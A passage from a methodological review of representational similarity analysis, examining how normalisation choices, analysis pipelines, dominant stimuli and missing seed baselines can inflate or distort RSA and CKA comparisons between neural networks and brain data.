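Some studies have found that untrained convolutional networks match the primary visual cortex (V1) as well as trained ones, or better. If they are right, much of early vision would follow from the architecture alone. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026) re-analysed an earlier result by the same author, based on scans of three people who saw 720 images. In the earlier result, the untrained network's RSA score with V1 was 0.030 higher than the trained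 network's, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.042.

The advantage came from a preprocessing choice. CKA subtracts each unit's mean over the stimuli, but RSA with correlation distance does not. If the voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures) have different average responses, all the images' patterns share a common profile.

To see how this affects the distances, suppose each pattern is the sum of a common profile of length 3 and an image-specific part, which has length 1 for faint images and 2 for high-contrast images. The image-specific parts are perpendicular to one another and to the profile, and each averages zero over the voxels.

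| Pair of images | Distance with the common profile | Distance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both faint | 1 − 9/10 = 0.10 | 1 |
| One of each | 1 − 9/√130 ≈ 0.21 | 1 |
| Both high-contrast | 1 − 9/13 ≈ 0.31 | 1 |

With the profile left in, the distances depend only on how strongly the voxels respond to each image. Two systems that respond more strongly to the same images will then have matching distances, even if they have nothing else in common.

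Leutenegger found this pattern in the real data. The 720 images came from a single scanning session per person, so normalising over all sessions left that session's average profile in place. Removing that profile reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Across 28 combinations of normalisation and distance measure, the untrained network was ahead across the whole interval in 5, the trained network was ahead across the whole interval in 9, and the interval included zero in 14.

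The results were clearer in a second dataset of eight people. With its standard normalisation, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. Leutenegger had predicted that the untrained network would have an advantage if the common profile was left in. It did, by 0.116 and in all eight people, but in only one of the 28 analyses. Removing the differences in response strength from both tables changed the advantage to −0.009.

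Regression did not support the original claim either. In both datasets, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one at every spatial resolution tested. But a simple model of brightness and contrast did better than any of the networks, so beating an untrained network was not evidence of a good model. Any claim about early vision should include a comparison with such simple image properties, which takes almost no effort.

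The re-analysis also gives an unusually complete record of its failed predictions, which were 24 of the 88 it prespecified. Its confidence intervals for the first dataset account for variation between images but not between people, and that dataset included only three people.

### Repeating an analysis with other pipelines

Sen Sarma, Boruah and Srivastava (2025), in *How Robust Are fMRI- and EEG-Based Representational Similarity Analysis?*, varied the processing of brain data more broadly. They processed one person's functional MRI scans with 335 alternatives to the original pipeline, changing the normalisation, the model of blood flow and the definition of the brain region. In their tests, 126 of these alternatives produced a table of distances related to the original one. For EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, all 250 pipelines did.

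The test used 19 shuffles for MRI, so its smallest valid p-value was 0.05, which is above the stated threshold of 0.025. With the ten shuffles used for EEG, the smallest was about 0.09. The 126 pipelines are therefore better described as showing some agreement with the original than as significant at the stated level. All the MRI tables also come from the same scans and share their noise, which should make agreement more likely. Even so, 209 pipelines failed, which is a bad sign for conclusions based on a single pipeline.

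They also used 52 pipelines to re-test a claim by Choksi and colleagues (2022) about which kinds of network best match four brain regions. The data came from five people and 50 images.

| Region | Original result | Result over 52 pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform area | Vision models and models trained on images with text both beat language models | No robust significant differences |
| Visual region | No significant differences | Image–text models first, then vision, then language, all significant in 13 pipelines |
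| Parahippocampal area | No significant differences | Image–text models beat vision models in 13 pipelines, and vision models beat image–text models in at least 10 |

The contradictory results for the parahippocampal area are the most worrying, because a researcher could have published either one with a significant p-value. The tests treated each network as an independent sample, but there were only two image–text models, and several of the vision models were variants of one design. Even a result that held across analysis pipelines would therefore apply to these networks rather than to image–text training in general.

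### Blocks in the CKA maps of large networks

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2021) computed CKA between every pair of layers within a network. In very wide or deep networks, the resulting map contained a large block of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations, which could suggest that these layers do almost nothing.

Their 2022 follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of dominant images that shared a simple property, such as background colour. The dominant images and their shared property could differ between training seeds. The block in each map was real, but it reflected how the layers represented a few images, and retraining the network did not reproduce the representation inside it.

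To see how few images this takes, suppose two layers process 1,000 images. For 990 of them, the activation vectors have length 1 and an effective dimension of 50, and the two layers arrange them in unrelated ways. In both layers, the activation vectors of the other ten images have length 10 and all point in one separate direction.

| Score | All 1,000 images | Without the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.05 |
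| Average after shuffling | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| RSA with ranks | about 0.06 | 0 |

Variance along the shared direction accounts for about 98% of the squared entries in each table, so CKA depends almost entirely on ten images. A permutation test would correctly give the smallest possible p-value, because the layers do agree on those ten. Debiased CKA would also stay near 0.98, because most of the agreement is in entries that compare different images, which lie off the diagonal.

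The simplest check is to leave out the stimuli with the longest activation vectors and recompute the score. The jackknife values for single stimuli are less useful here because removing one of ten dominant images leaves the other nine. An effective dimension of about 4, as in this example, is a warning sign when a layer has hundreds of units.

### Shared features and shared algorithms

Some researchers go beyond overall similarity and claim that different networks contain the same features. Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, matched the features of different language models by how closely their activations correlate. The matched features were arranged more similarly than randomly paired ones.

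Random pairing is a reasonable control for the claim that the feature sets are related at all, but it doesn't show how much of a model's feature set is shared. Measuring that requires a ceiling, because even autoencoders retrained on a single network share only part of their features. The result could also come largely from features for particular words, which any two models of English would have. Randomising the later blocks while keeping the trained embeddings would show how much these word features contribute.

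Searching thousands of features also creates a multiple-testing problem within a single model. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, searched 512 highly active features of Pythia-70M for ones related to the sentiment of film reviews. The method pairs each feature with an artificial copy that preserves the correlations between features but has no link to the reviews' labels. A real feature should predict the labels better than its copy.

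This selected 129 features at a false-discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false. The guarantee assumes that the activations follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to select a feature doesn't show that. Nobody appears to have applied this kind of control to features matched across models.

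**Modular addition** is one of the few tasks where many complete training runs can be compared. In the dispute described earlier, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied hundreds of circuits, which addressed the worry that a few hand-picked runs were unusual. But they also disagreed with Zhong and colleagues because they compared whole groups of neurons, which Zhong and colleagues had not.

A similarity score would have been poor evidence in this dispute. Suppose every network adds modulo 113 by the same method, using five circles of equal variance with frequencies drawn at random from the 56 available. Linear CKA between two networks is then the fraction of frequencies they share. It averages 5/56 ≈ 0.09, and about 61% of pairs score exactly zero. A researcher who compared only one pair would probably report that the two networks use different algorithms, but a seed baseline would show that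 such low scores are normal.

A high similarity score also does not prove that two networks share a circuit. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of networks on handwritten digits and used an additional training objective to change how one group's units were organised. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups differed in their connections, in which parts of the input mattered, and in how well they handled unusual data. These differences are enough to support the conclusion even if the scores were not exactly equal.

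### The controls in ten recent papers

Ten papers from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of current practice. They are a convenience sample from a search for papers that base a conclusion on a similarity score and describe at least some controls. This selection favours careful papers, and ten is too few to estimate how often the field as a whole reports these controls.

The table covers eight other published claims. A dash means there is no entry, not that the paper lacks the control. The last column gives the approximate score of unrelated representations.

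| Paper | Stimuli | Units per layer | Copies of each network | Null or reference | Uncertainty | Choice of layer | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,024 | — | 1 | 1,000 permutations | Standard deviation over pairs | Best pair | 0.09 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 1,024 | 1,280–1,536 | 1 | Random set of stimuli | None | Best block | 0.01 |
| Höfling and colleagues | 102 | 5,919 | 1 | Similarity between brains | Bootstrap over people | Best on separate stimuli | 0 |
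| Leutenegger | 720 | 32 | 5 | Untrained networks | Bootstrap over stimuli | Fixed in advance | 0 |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues | 50 | — | 1 | 52 pipelines | t-test over models | Fixed | 0 |
| Parra | 243 | — | 5 | Seed baseline | — | Average of later layers | Up to 0.11 |
| *Lost but not erased* | 500 | — | At least 2 | Seed baseline | — | Each layer | 0 |
| *Logic Before Language* | — | — | 3 | Maps from other seeds | — | All layers | — |

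The zeros come from studies that use RSA. This choice matters most for Höfling and colleagues, who have only 102 test stimuli. If their 5,919 dimensions were isotropic noise, ordinary CKA between two unrelated representations would be 0.98.

The other two papers use permutation tests. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses 1,000 permutations of rows and 95% bootstrap intervals. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies RSA to tables of similarities between monkey neurons. Its permutation test shuffles the neurons' labels, as Mantel's test does, rather than single entries of a table.

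**A direction of convergence.** Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, claim that vision models converge towards language models more than the reverse. For each stimulus, they find its ten nearest neighbours in one network, then the ten nearest neighbours of each of those in the other network. Their score is the share of stimuli for which this second set of neighbours includes the original stimulus.

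The score was 0.577 when the first step was in the language model and 0.566 when it was in the vision model. The paper interprets this gap of about 0.010 as movement towards language. The gap had the same sign in 530 of 638 pairs, but these pairs come from only 22 vision models and 29 language models.

Even unrelated networks can produce a gap of this size. After shuffling, a stimulus that appears in m of the second network's neighbour lists is reached with probability of about 1 − (1 − m/1023)¹⁰. If every stimulus appears in ten lists, the chance score is 0.094. If a quarter of the stimuli appear in 40 lists each and the rest appear in none, the chance score falls to 0.083. A language model in which a few stimuli appear in very many neighbour lists would therefore give a gap in the reported direction even if it were unrelated to the vision model.

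Subtracting the average shuffled score in each direction would show how much of the gap has this origin, whereas only swapping the labels of the two directions would not. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations also show that a difference in how tightly two networks cluster their stimuli is enough to create a gap. The gap was positive at every model size but did not depend on size, so it is hard to see as evidence of movement in any direction.

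They also report that language models agree with one another more than vision models do, with an average CKA of 0.904 against 0.857. The p-value for the ordering of model types is below 0.001, but the test compares 406 language pairs with 231 vision pairs as if the pairs were independent.

Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision models into alignment and measured how far each image's position in each model remained from its average across models. Images with small deviations, which the vision models represented similarly, gave up to twice as much similarity between vision and language models as random images did.

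The random set is a useful control because it goes through the same search for the best language-model block. But the paper gives no interval, so readers can't tell how much the result would change with another random set. A bootstrap over the 1,024 images that left out copies of the same image would have given an interval with little compute.

All four layers have more units than images, so even unrelated representations are easy to rotate onto one another. Hosseini and colleagues partly address this by fitting the common arrangement to three models and testing the fourth. The deviations of the same image then correlated at 0.21 to 0.43, so they are not just noise. But images with longer activation vectors tend to have larger deviations in every model, which could produce part of this correlation.

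The result held up when they removed a quarter of the images. Dropping the images with the largest deviations raised the similarity for every pair of models, and dropping those with the smallest lowered it. Both versions leave 768 images and use ten neighbours, so their chance scores are about the same and can't explain the difference.

Half of the papers in the table use only one copy of each network, so their conclusions apply only to those copies unless other evidence shows that seeds matter little. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights*, which compares multiple copies, reports that after training, CKA averaged 0.75 between networks trained on the same dataset and 0.42 between networks trained on different datasets. Before training, the two kinds of pair did not detectably differ. The same-dataset and untrained comparisons together justify attributing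 the gap to training on different data, which the 0.42 alone would not have done.
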